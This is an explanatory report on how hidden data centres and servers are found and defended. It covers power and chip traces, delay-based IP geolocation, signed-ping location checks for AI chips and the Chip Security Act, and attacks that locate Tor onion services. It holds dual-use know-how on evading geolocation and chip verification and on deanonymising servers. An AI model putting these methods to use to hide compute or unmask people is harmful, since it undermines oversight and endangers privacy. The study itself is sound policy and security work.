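# How Hidden Data Centres Are Found and How They Are Defended

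## What does it mean to hide a data centre, and from whom?

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers (the computers behind websites, bank records, phone apps and artificial intelligence) along with their power, cooling and network connections. Operators sometimes try to keep them secret, for different reasons. A developer may not want rivals to learn where it plans to build. A hosting firm that serves criminals wants its machines out of reach of the police. A government that had signed a treaty limiting AI might want to keep training models at a site the other signatories did not know about. No such treaty exists yet, though researchers have proposed several.

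### What a data centre needs

The largest AI sites are hard to overlook. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, sits on 875 acres and will need about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for the population of Seattle. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.

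The operator needs high-voltage lines to bring in that much electricity, and a substation, a fenced yard of transformers, to step the voltage down. Some operators also build gas turbines on the site. Diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails, and plans for one site in Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier include 238 of them. Diesel exhaust is regulated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a US data centre with such generators normally needs an air quality permit, and that local governments often put the application online.

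Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry that heat away fast enough, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid warms a separate loop of water, which carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers. This equipment has to stand in the open air, and at a big site it fills long rows beside the buildings or on their roofs. One exception is Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

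Somebody also has to lay fibre-optic cable to the site, and the network company at the other end knows where the cable goes. The connection leaves an electronic trace too, because a server that answers requests over the internet normally does so from an IP address, the number that network equipment uses to deliver data to it. An IP address identifies a connection, not a street address, but anyone who knows it can send the server messages and time the replies.

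Distance from users hardly limits where an AI data centre can be built. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The main constraint is power, so someone searching for a hidden site is more likely to find it by following transmission lines than by looking near big cities.

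Builders and technicians can also reveal a site. They work for many different firms, and nobody can vet them all. "All the workers working out there tell the whole town," said Stacie McDonald, who helps developers deal with residents, at a conference covered in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). Developers wait at least a year for large generators, so a supplier can have a record of the order long before the site opens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that treaty inspectors could use suppliers' documents to find hidden sites.

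Chips also leave a paper trail, because so few companies make them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI treaties. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are. Still, Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that even classified government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

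Most of these traces are smaller at smaller sites. In July 2026, police in Johor, Malaysia, raided three houses and a shop-house and seized 71 Bitcoin-mining machines (Malay Mail, *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines*, 2026). An operation of that size doesn't need its own substation or a crew of thousands. The gang had also wired its machines to bypass the electricity meters, so their consumption was never billed. Police and the power company shared intelligence and still found the operation after about a month.

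### From chips to megawatts

The size of an AI site usually means its computing capacity, which is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI puts that peak at about 1.98 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing a site's total performance by this figure gives its H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.

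Electricity follows from a multiplication, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out:

power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

The system overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, switches and storage around the AI chips, and Epoch AI uses 1.82 for H100 servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity that enters the facility divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, lighting and losses add a fifth to the computing equipment's power use. The server version of the H100 is rated at 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.82 gives 1.27 kW, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 1.53 kW per chip.

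Published figures differ largely because they stop at different steps in this calculation or are rounded. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 chips, which includes the power used by the servers but not by the rest of the building.

| What the figure counts | Per H100 | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
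|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 1 kW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Servers only (Scher and Thiergart) | 1.3 kW | 13 MW | 130 MW |
| Servers and building, at a PUE of 1.2 | 1.5 kW | 15 MW | 150 MW |

So 10,000 chips draw roughly 10 to 15 MW, and 100,000 draw 100 to 150 MW. A less efficient building can draw more. At a PUE of 1.4, which Epoch AI assumes for operators other than the biggest cloud companies, each chip accounts for nearly 1.8 kW.

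The range fits H100s, but other chips can fall well outside it. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s and 946 MW of power for its computing equipment, or under 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger site at 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. Someone who has measured a site's power still has to work out which chips are inside before saying much about how much computing it can do.

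### Owners, tenants and clouds

A data centre's tenant is the organisation whose computing runs there, and it often does not own the facility. In a colocation facility, several tenants rent space for their own servers. In cloud computing, the customer rents the servers too, from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and uses them remotely. Leading AI companies depend heavily on cloud computing. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

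A cloud customer normally picks a region, such as Sydney, rather than a building. The provider divides the region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, and designs the zones to fail independently. A bank can therefore know which city its records are in, and that a fire in one zone should not destroy the copies in another, without learning the data centres' addresses.

The most sensitive things in an AI company's data centre may be the files containing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists model weights, specialised chips, software and training data among the assets that foreign intelligence services might target.

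### Four different secrets

Calling a data centre secret can mean that outsiders do not know it exists, where it is, who the tenant is, or which part of it holds the valuable machines. An operator can lose one of these secrets and keep the rest.

Existence is the hardest of these to hide at scale, but developers can keep a planned site secret for a while. In December 2023 the development corporation of Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a shell company named Balloonist LLC. The NDA barred the corporation from revealing even that a project existed. The following July the city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with a second shell company, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data centre. Residents first heard of a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA was signed, according to Wisconsin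 Watch's *At least four Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026). The site covers 520 acres. A more serious case would be an undeclared cluster, a large group of AI chips that a state hides from a body entitled to know about it.

A data centre's location can stay secret even when people know it exists. AWS was known to have data centres in northern Virginia, but it kept most of the addresses secret until October 2018, when WikiLeaks published what appeared to be an internal Amazon document listing roughly 100 sites, 38 of them in Virginia (Axios, 2018). AWS declined to comment to DCD, a trade publication. Much of the concealment had come from renting space in other companies' buildings. Six of the eight Sydney addresses were colocation facilities, according to iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked*. Staff badges at one building carried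 the name "Vandalay Industries", according to WikiLeaks commentary reproduced in a UCI Libraries research guide.

The tenant's identity is often hidden even when the site is in plain view. People in Monrovia, Indiana, learned in early 2025 that a 391-acre "Project Louie" was coming to the edge of their town, but Google did not announce that it was the developer until October, according to Indiana Public Media's *How NDAs are hiding data center details from the public* (2026). In Virginia's Roanoke Valley, the land agreement names Clearview Dynamics. WVTF's *Regional authority no longer under NDA* (2026) reports that the regional authority has been released from its NDA but still will not identify Clearview's parent company, citing an ethical obligation. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all promised during 2026 to stop signing NDAs with local officials, although Saxena points out that the promises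 do not always bind their partners and contractors. Even the developer's name may not reveal who uses the machines, since many AI supercomputers are open to remote customers through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

The secret can also be a single room. AT&T's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco was not secret, but only workers with clearances from the National Security Agency (NSA) could enter Room 641A, built on its sixth floor in 2002. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*, AT&T technician Mark Klein noticed that the fibre-optic cables he looked after on the seventh floor also ran down to that room. His documents became evidence in a lawsuit against the company, and EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* made part of that evidence public in 2006. The equivalent at an AI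 company would be the hall, or the few racks, where the model weights are stored.

### Who is looking

Different searchers need different information. Someone trying to steal model weights has to know which data centre tenant holds them and would like to know which room they are in, while a missile crew may need only the address.

Police with legal authority can enter a data centre and seize its machines. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dutch financial investigators searched two data centres and three business premises and took 800 servers from a hosting business that they linked to Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. In another Dutch case, police seized dozens of servers from Virtualine, a company that had promised complete anonymity, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according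 to Cybernews' *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown*. These powers generally stop at the border, so police need help from their foreign counterparts to act abroad.

Intelligence services recruit insiders, intercept communications and break into networks, even in countries that would never admit a foreign detective. They publish little, so any public account of what searchers can do is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can. Armed forces also have reconnaissance aircraft, which capture more detail than satellites but need access to the airspace. They can also attack what they find, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Gulf region.

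Treaty inspectors for AI do not exist yet. Under the proposals, they would have the right to enter a building openly and search every room, which spies do not have. Scher and colleagues remark that a data centre is immediately recognisable from the inside, and Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check declared sites for hidden rooms. However, inspectors need to know where to start looking, and the host state's authorities will usually have better records of chip purchases and electricity use than any foreigner does.

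Researchers cannot enter sites or compel anyone to cooperate, but they have time and are free to publish. Epoch AI has combined permits, company statements and commercial satellite images to build a public catalogue of 96 AI data centres. Journalists can protect sources and request public records, though these requests often fail. When reporters in Indiana asked 26 communities for their data-centre NDAs, two had signed them, 12 said they had no such records and 12 never answered, according to Indiana Public Media.

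Residents have the best view of a site, although they have the least access to documents about it. They watch the lorries arrive and talk to the crews every day, and they don't have to know beforehand where to look. In Monrovia, residents still couldn't learn the owner's name this way, and a cover story might satisfy a hidden site's neighbours for years.

Hidden data centres leave many traces, and many parties are looking for them. Anyone who runs or worries about such a site therefore has reason to ask how locations are discovered in practice and what a defender should rely on once a location is known.

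## How closely can network measurements place a server?

Someone who knows a server's IP address but not its location can estimate the location by messaging the server from several places and timing the replies. Geolocation means estimating where a device is from measurements or records, and this method is called delay-based geolocation. A quick reply can only have come from nearby, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

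### From milliseconds to kilometres

The measurer starts with a landmark, a computer at a known place. The landmark sends the server a ping, a short message that asks only for a reply, and records the round-trip time, which runs from sending the message to receiving the answer. Because the signal has to go out and come back, each millisecond accounts for at most 100 km of distance:

distance from landmark (km) ≤ 100 × round-trip time (ms)

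On a map, this places the server somewhere inside a circle around the landmark, in an unknown direction. A second landmark adds another circle, and the server has to lie where the two overlap.

Suppose landmark A is 500 km west of landmark B. The server answers A in 3 ms and B in 4 ms, so it is within 300 km of A and 400 km of B. The circles around A and B with these radii overlap in a lens-shaped area that stretches from 100 km to 300 km east of A and reaches 240 km north and south of the line between the landmarks. This area is about 66,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lithuania and less than a quarter of the area of A's circle.

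Real routes make the estimate less precise. Cables follow roads and coastlines, two networks may exchange traffic only in some distant city, and busy routers hold messages in queues. To reduce the effect of queues, measurers repeat the ping, typically 10 to 20 times, and keep the shortest time, according to the survey *Internet Location Verification* (2018). Repeating the ping does not remove the delay caused by detours. If the route from B ran through a city that added 400 km in each direction, the round trip would take 8 ms, and B's circle would be wide enough to contain all of A's, so the measurement from B would not narrow the estimate.

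### Constraint-based geolocation and its successors

Padmanabhan and Subramanian published one of the first delay-based methods, GeoPing, in 2001. It compared a target's delays with those of reference machines, so it could only return the position of one of those machines. Gueye and colleagues introduced the overlapping circles in 2004 under the name constraint-based geolocation. They also found a way to shrink the circles, and *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) still uses it.

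Each landmark first pings the other landmarks, whose distances it can look up. The measurer plots these round-trip times against distance and draws the tightest straight line that stays below all the points, called the bestline:

round-trip time = a + b × distance

Here a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time per kilometre. For a server that answers in r milliseconds, the line gives a maximum distance of (r − a) / b. Suppose both landmarks in the example have a fixed delay of 0.5 ms plus 1 ms for every 90 km. A's limit falls from 300 to 225 km and B's from 400 to 315 km. The overlap shrinks to 40 km wide and 200 km tall, about a twelfth of its former area.

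The smaller circles may leave the server out if the route to it is faster than any route between the landmarks. Katz-Bassett and colleagues showed in 2006 that signals on all but 0.04% of the paths they measured averaged less than four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 67 km per millisecond of round trip. In the example, using that speed as the limit gives circles of 200 and 267 km, which do not meet. A measurer who wants to prove a location impossible has good reason to keep to the looser limit, as Ye and colleagues do.

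Later, Katz-Bassett and colleagues located the routers along the way together with the target, and Wong and colleagues included areas where the target cannot be as well as areas where it must be. Others replaced hard limits with probabilities. Spotter, for example, fits a single statistical model of delay and distance to all the landmarks together, according to *BFT-PoLoc* (2024). *Modelling of IP Geolocation by use of Latency Measurements* (2020) notes that nearly all these methods depend heavily on where the landmarks are.

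Timing alone will rarely identify the building a server is in. Each kilometre of distance adds a hundredth of a millisecond to the round-trip time, and a cable that detours through the next town adds more than that.

### Clues from names and records

Traceroute, a standard network tool, lists the routers that a message passes through on its way to a server, with a round-trip time for each. The last router before the server is often in the same city, and it may answer even when the server does not. Network engineers often put an airport code or a city's abbreviation in a router's name, so "fra" suggests Frankfurt. Names go out of date when engineers move equipment, but round-trip times can expose the mistake. For example, a router named "fra" that answers a probe from Madrid within 5 ms cannot be in Frankfurt.

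Address registries, the bodies that hand out IP addresses, publish who holds each block, but the postal address in the record may be a head office a continent away from the servers. Records of exchange points, the sites where networks connect to one another, can be more useful. Public directories list which networks are present at each site, often with the name of the building. If the delays point to one city and a company's network appears in only two buildings there, a searcher knows to check those two first. The servers may still be elsewhere, connected to one of those buildings by a private cable.

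Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo sell databases of estimated locations for IP addresses. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) explains that they combine registry entries and routing data with pings, traceroutes and geofeeds, which are files in which network operators state where their addresses are in use. Ye and colleagues caution that many operators publish no geofeeds, and that published ones can be out of date or wrong. An operator hiding a data centre also has a reason to list a false location.

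### How accurate are the results?

The databases do well on ordinary fixed lines in rich countries. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four of them against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. These places were schools that run speed tests for a UNICEF project and the sites of RIPE Atlas probes, small measuring devices that volunteers plug into their networks. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks.

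Accuracy also varied by region. The databases were more than 100 km out for 9–20% of the European observations, 53–61% of the Asian and 66–72% of the African. They named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of the error to the databases' practice of assigning a single location to each block of neighbouring addresses. About a third of the blocks the researchers could check spanned more than 100 km. MaxMind publishes an accuracy radius with each estimate, but the true position lay outside it 51% of the time.

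These figures describe homes, offices and schools better than data centres. Marques and Gasser point out that they may also overstate the databases' accuracy, because the probes' positions are public and a database company could copy them.

Marques and Gasser, who work for IPinfo and rank its database first, used the probes differently. They took round-trip times from probes to millions of other addresses and checked whether each database's location fell inside the circles. On 30 June 2026, between 89% and 98% of locations for IPv4 addresses, the older type, fell inside. The range was 79% to 96% for IPv4 routers and 71% to 85% for IPv6 addresses, the newer type. A location outside the circles must be wrong, provided the probe is where its owner says, but one inside can also be wrong because the circles may be huge.

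*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the databases on looking glasses, which are more like the machines at issue here. Network operators make these servers public so that outsiders can see routes from inside their networks. The study counted a database as correct if it placed a looking glass within 20 km of its actual location. Cases where every database was correct formed the second-largest group, but the study still recommends checking a database before relying on it.

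Ye and colleagues tested how closely timing can locate a machine without such records. In August 2026 they ran 42 servers in 29 countries for 20 days and waited for contact from the automated programs that constantly scan the internet for machines that respond. Each time one connected, the researchers completed the connection and timed the exchange. They recorded 289,746 scanning addresses this way, more than half of which never answered a ping. A firewall that blocks pings therefore does not prevent this kind of measurement if the machine behind it starts connections of its own.

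| Servers that timed the address | Addresses located | Median radius of the possible area | Share with a radius of 250 km or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 24,098 | 7,442 km | 2% |
| 10–19 | 9,838 | 1,039 km | 21% |
| 20 or more | 4,373 | 427 km | 39% |

Even the radius in the last row corresponds to an area slightly larger than France. The researchers did not know where the scanners really were, so the radii show the size of the area consistent with the timings, not the error of the estimates. The timings also conflicted more often when more landmarks were used. The circles had no common overlap for 7% of the addresses timed by three or four landmark servers, and for 36% of those timed by 20 or more.

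Disproving a server's location was easier than finding the right one, since it takes only one landmark rather than at least three. Ye and colleagues tested 113,655 addresses and found that MaxMind or IPinfo had placed 6,852 of them somewhere that the speed of light ruled out. They regard disproof as the main use of their method.

### Answering late and answering early

A server can delay its replies, which can make it look farther away than it is. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius of the circle, but the circle still contains the server, so a method based on maximum distances only becomes less precise. Delay does more harm to methods that estimate distance from round-trip time, because it can make them put the server in the wrong place.

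A server can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it cannot make itself seem closer than physics allows. A reply that needs the contents of a message cannot leave before the message arrives, and it cannot travel faster than light. Over fibre, the server can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round trip. Radio signals cross air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so the limit that no equipment can beat is 150 km per millisecond of round trip. A measurer can therefore verify a claim that a server is near a landmark, but not a claim that it is far from one.

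### When the front end answers

A fast reply proves only that something nearby answered. Many servers sit behind a relay, a machine that accepts visitors' connections and passes their requests on. Visitors see the relay's IP address, and the relay answers their pings. If the relay is in Amsterdam and the server is in Jakarta, measurements from good landmarks will correctly place the relay in Amsterdam but won't locate the server.

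Content delivery networks do this on a large scale. They keep copies of websites on machines in many cities, so that each visitor gets a reply from a nearby one. Website owners mostly use them for speed and protection against floods of traffic, but the networks also hide the origin server, which holds the original site. When a visitor asks for something the front end has not stored, the request has to travel to the origin and back. The extra wait limits how far away the origin can be, but only loosely, because it includes the time the origin takes to prepare the answer.

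Some of these networks use anycast, in which machines in many places share one IP address and internet routing sends each message to one of them, usually nearby. Landmarks in London and Tokyo might both get a reply in 2 ms, which would put the server within 200 km of each, although the cities are more than 9,000 km apart. Marques and Gasser use such contradictions to identify and exclude addresses with more than one location, since no single answer could be right. Even with these addresses excluded, the number of IPv6 addresses that each database put in an impossible place rose by 15,000 to 25,000 when RIPE Atlas began regular measurements of popular sites such as YouTube and LinkedIn in June 2026.

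A relay hides a server from people measuring the network, but the relay's operator needs the server's address to pass requests on, and police can ask for it. Onion services, which visitors reach through the Tor network, avoid this weakness by using a chain of relays, none of which has the addresses of both the visitor and the server.

### Asking the chip itself

Regulators who want to locate AI chips can avoid the front-end problem by having each chip sign its replies. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

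The scheme relies on a private key that recent AI chips already contain. Each chip uses this secret number to produce digital signatures. A trusted landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs and returns. The landmark then checks the signature and the round-trip time. Nobody can produce the signature without the key or prepare it in advance. A relay next to the landmark would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer, which would lengthen the round trip.

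Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid signature within 10 ms, the signer is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least 25 ms to reply by fibre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that this method is far less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It is precise enough for rules that depend on which country a chip is in.

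The reply shows where the key is, which is also where the chip is unless someone has extracted the key. With an extracted key, a small computer in Malaysia can sign the reply while the chip works in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem, one that matters more if states ever use the method to check a treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key.

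*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses several other attacks. A smuggler can add delay to obscure a chip's position, but this achieves little if the chip must prove its location by answering quickly. Private fibre and fast connections can make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is if distance is estimated from ordinary internet routes. They cannot beat the physical limit on signal speed, so a landmark near the permitted site that accepts only very short round trips leaves less room for this trick. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the timings. In response, the paper proposes a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a central register of where each chip belongs.

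They also point out that the method does not detect diversion between export and installation, however many landmarks it uses, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond. Officials would notice only that an expected chip had never reported.

Despite these weaknesses, the scheme compares well with the alternatives. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged only physical inspections and signed pings to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signed pings did. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic prototype with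 Nvidia's H100.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers stood in for the missing equipment when inspectors came. A replica without the original chip's key could not have signed a reply.

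Signed pings can keep an operator's address more private than a visit would. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the device can deliberately delay its reply until it only just proves that the device is in the permitted region. The regulator then learns the country and little else. A landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more exactly, so the operator's privacy depends on where the landmarks are and who decides how fast a reply must be.

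Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The prototype and the cost estimates weaken the first objection, but the second is right because Chinese companies can legally rent chips in foreign data centres, and a signed ping does not show who is using the chip.

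### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), the company announced on 30 November 2026 that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the software, so that export officials can audit where the chips are and whether they are genuine. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering only some of these providers.

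Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Customers who mean to divert chips are unlikely to run the software on them, so it will mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners cooperate.

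Nvidia still inspects customers' sites. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had visited a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Nvidia stopped shipments after it could not get permission to open certain boxes at one site, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

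The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

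The bill may not make signed pings compulsory. Avellar and Grunewald quote it as calling for location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Companies could satisfy it with inspections, sworn statements or pings, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not force companies to build in tracking technology and accepts some of their existing security practices. A sworn statement is a much weaker check than a signature with a time limit, so the law's value would depend heavily on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

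The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster adds that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

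By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress still has to vote on that package, which it has passed every year for half a century. The act would help officials find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which every advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

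## How are servers behind anonymity networks found?

Tor is a free anonymity network that sends each connection through a circuit, a chain of relays that volunteers run on computers around the world. The user's software wraps each message in one layer of encryption for each relay. Each relay removes one layer and can see only the addresses immediately before and after it in the circuit. Only the first relay can therefore see the user's IP address, and only the last can see the destination.

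An onion service is a server that visitors reach through Tor, which hides the visitors' and the server's IP addresses from each other. Its address ends in .onion and comes from a cryptographic key, which carries no information about location. Activists, journalists, software developers and criminals all run onion services. Tor's statistics show hundreds of thousands of onion addresses a day (Constantinides and Vassiliou, 2026, *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services*).

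### How visitor and server meet

A visitor and an onion service find each other in five steps:

1. The server chooses a few relays, three by default, as introduction points. It builds a circuit to each and keeps it open for 18 to 24 hours.
2. The server publishes a signed list of its introduction points in a directory, where anyone who has the onion address can look it up.
3. The visitor reads the list, chooses another relay as the rendezvous point and builds a circuit to it.
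4. Through an introduction point, the visitor tells the server which rendezvous point to use.
5. The server builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point, which joins the two circuits and passes data between them.

Both sides know the rendezvous point's address, but neither learns the other's. Someone hoping to use delay-based geolocation has no address to ping.

Tor has to be fast enough for web browsing, so its relays don't deliberately delay traffic. A burst of data leaves a circuit with much the same timing as when it entered, so an observer who can see both ends can match the two. A visitor to an onion service already controls one end, and most published attacks are ways of observing the server's end.

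### Relays next to the server

In *Locating Hidden Servers* (2006), Øverlier and Syverson located onion services using a single Tor relay. Tor had about 250 relays at the time, and a server picked new ones for every circuit. The researchers set up two onion services of their own, one in Europe and one in the United States, and added a relay that advertised a false uptime and the maximum bandwidth so that servers would choose it often. They then connected to each service hundreds of times and compared the timing of their requests with the traffic on every circuit through the relay. If matching traffic came from an address that wasn't on the public list of relays, that address belonged to the server.

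The first match took between 3 and 28 minutes. A server that was also a public relay would be harder to pick out, but the researchers could look for the address that appeared most often next to their relay. In four tests, the right address accounted for 46% to 71% of the matches. They estimated that an hour or two of data would be enough to identify the server.

The attack worked because the searcher could connect to the server repeatedly. In one test the researchers' relay was next to the server in about 17 of 676 circuits, or 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of being next to the server at least once in *k* connections is 1 − 0.975^*k*, which is 92% after 100 connections.

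Dingledine (2006), in *Tor security advisory*, told operators to upgrade, switch off their onion services or manually set half a dozen entry relays. The upgrade introduced guard relays. A server now picks a small set of guards, typically three, and uses only these as the first relay in its circuits for a long time. If each guard has a 2.5% chance of belonging to the searcher, the chance that at least one does is about 7%. Connecting more often doesn't raise that chance until the server changes its guards.

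Guards hide the server's address, but an attacker can still identify the guards. When Øverlier and Syverson repeated the attack on a server with three guards, their relay was second in the circuit, and they identified the guards within a few hours. A searcher who knows the guard can try to break into it or watch its traffic. The researchers therefore proposed adding more layers of guards, and Tor later adopted the idea under the name Vanguards. In the default version, Vanguards-Lite, the server picks the second relay from a set of four and keeps each of the four for 1 to 12 days. The optional full version also limits the third relay to a fixed set.

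### Heat and clock skew

In *Hot or Not*, Murdoch (2006) found a way to locate a server without running any relay. Computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at quite the same rate, so a computer's clock runs fast or slow at a small, constant rate called clock skew. Kohno and colleagues showed in 2005 that a machine's skew stays stable to within 1 to 2 parts per million, while different machines, even of the same model, can differ by up to 50 parts per million, or 4.3 seconds a day.

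Kohno and colleagues estimated that clock skew gives 4 to 6 bits of information about a machine's identity, enough to sort machines into 16 to 64 groups. With 3,000 candidates, a searcher would still have about 50 to 190 machines in each group on average.

Murdoch's method changes the clock skew deliberately. The searcher downloads a file from the onion service repeatedly for two hours. The extra work heats the server's processor and the clock's crystal, which shifts the clock's rate. The searcher then stops for two hours to let the server cool. Throughout, the searcher connects directly to each candidate machine and reads the timestamps that computers routinely attach to the data they send. The server is the candidate whose clock changes rate as the downloads start and stop.

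In Murdoch's tests, the downloads changed the temperature by only 1 to 1.5 °C. The clock's rate varied by about 0.3 parts per million, or roughly a millisecond an hour. Network delays can vary by as much, but they only make timestamps arrive late. Murdoch fitted a line to the least delayed timestamps, subtracted the constant skew and could see the pattern clearly. One of the two machines' clocks ran faster when warm, the opposite of what he expected, but its pattern was just as visible.

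To avoid a chance match, the searcher can heat the server in a random sequence of on and off periods. An unrelated machine has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of matching a sequence of *n* bits. Murdoch estimated that the method could carry 2 to 8 bits an hour. With 3,000 candidates, a 20-bit sequence would produce 0.003 false matches on average and take between 2.5 and 10 hours.

These results came from a private Tor network, because the public one was too slow and unreliable at the time. In *Revealing tor hidden services by their clock skew*, Murdoch told Tor's users that there was no reason to panic and that known attacks would probably work better. In the comments on Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hot or Not*, he wrote that he had since used the technique "in anger" with good results, but did not describe the case.

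The method also needs a list of candidate servers that the searcher can contact directly. Many onion services then ran on public relays, which gave searchers such a list. But as Murdoch noted in a mailing-list message, *flooding attacks to discover hidden services*, Tor only requires a server to make outgoing connections. If a server accepts no direct connections, the searcher gets no timestamps from it to compare. Operators can also defend a server by keeping its processor fully loaded or by fitting a clock crystal in a temperature-controlled oven. Adding random errors to the timestamps helps little because the errors average out.

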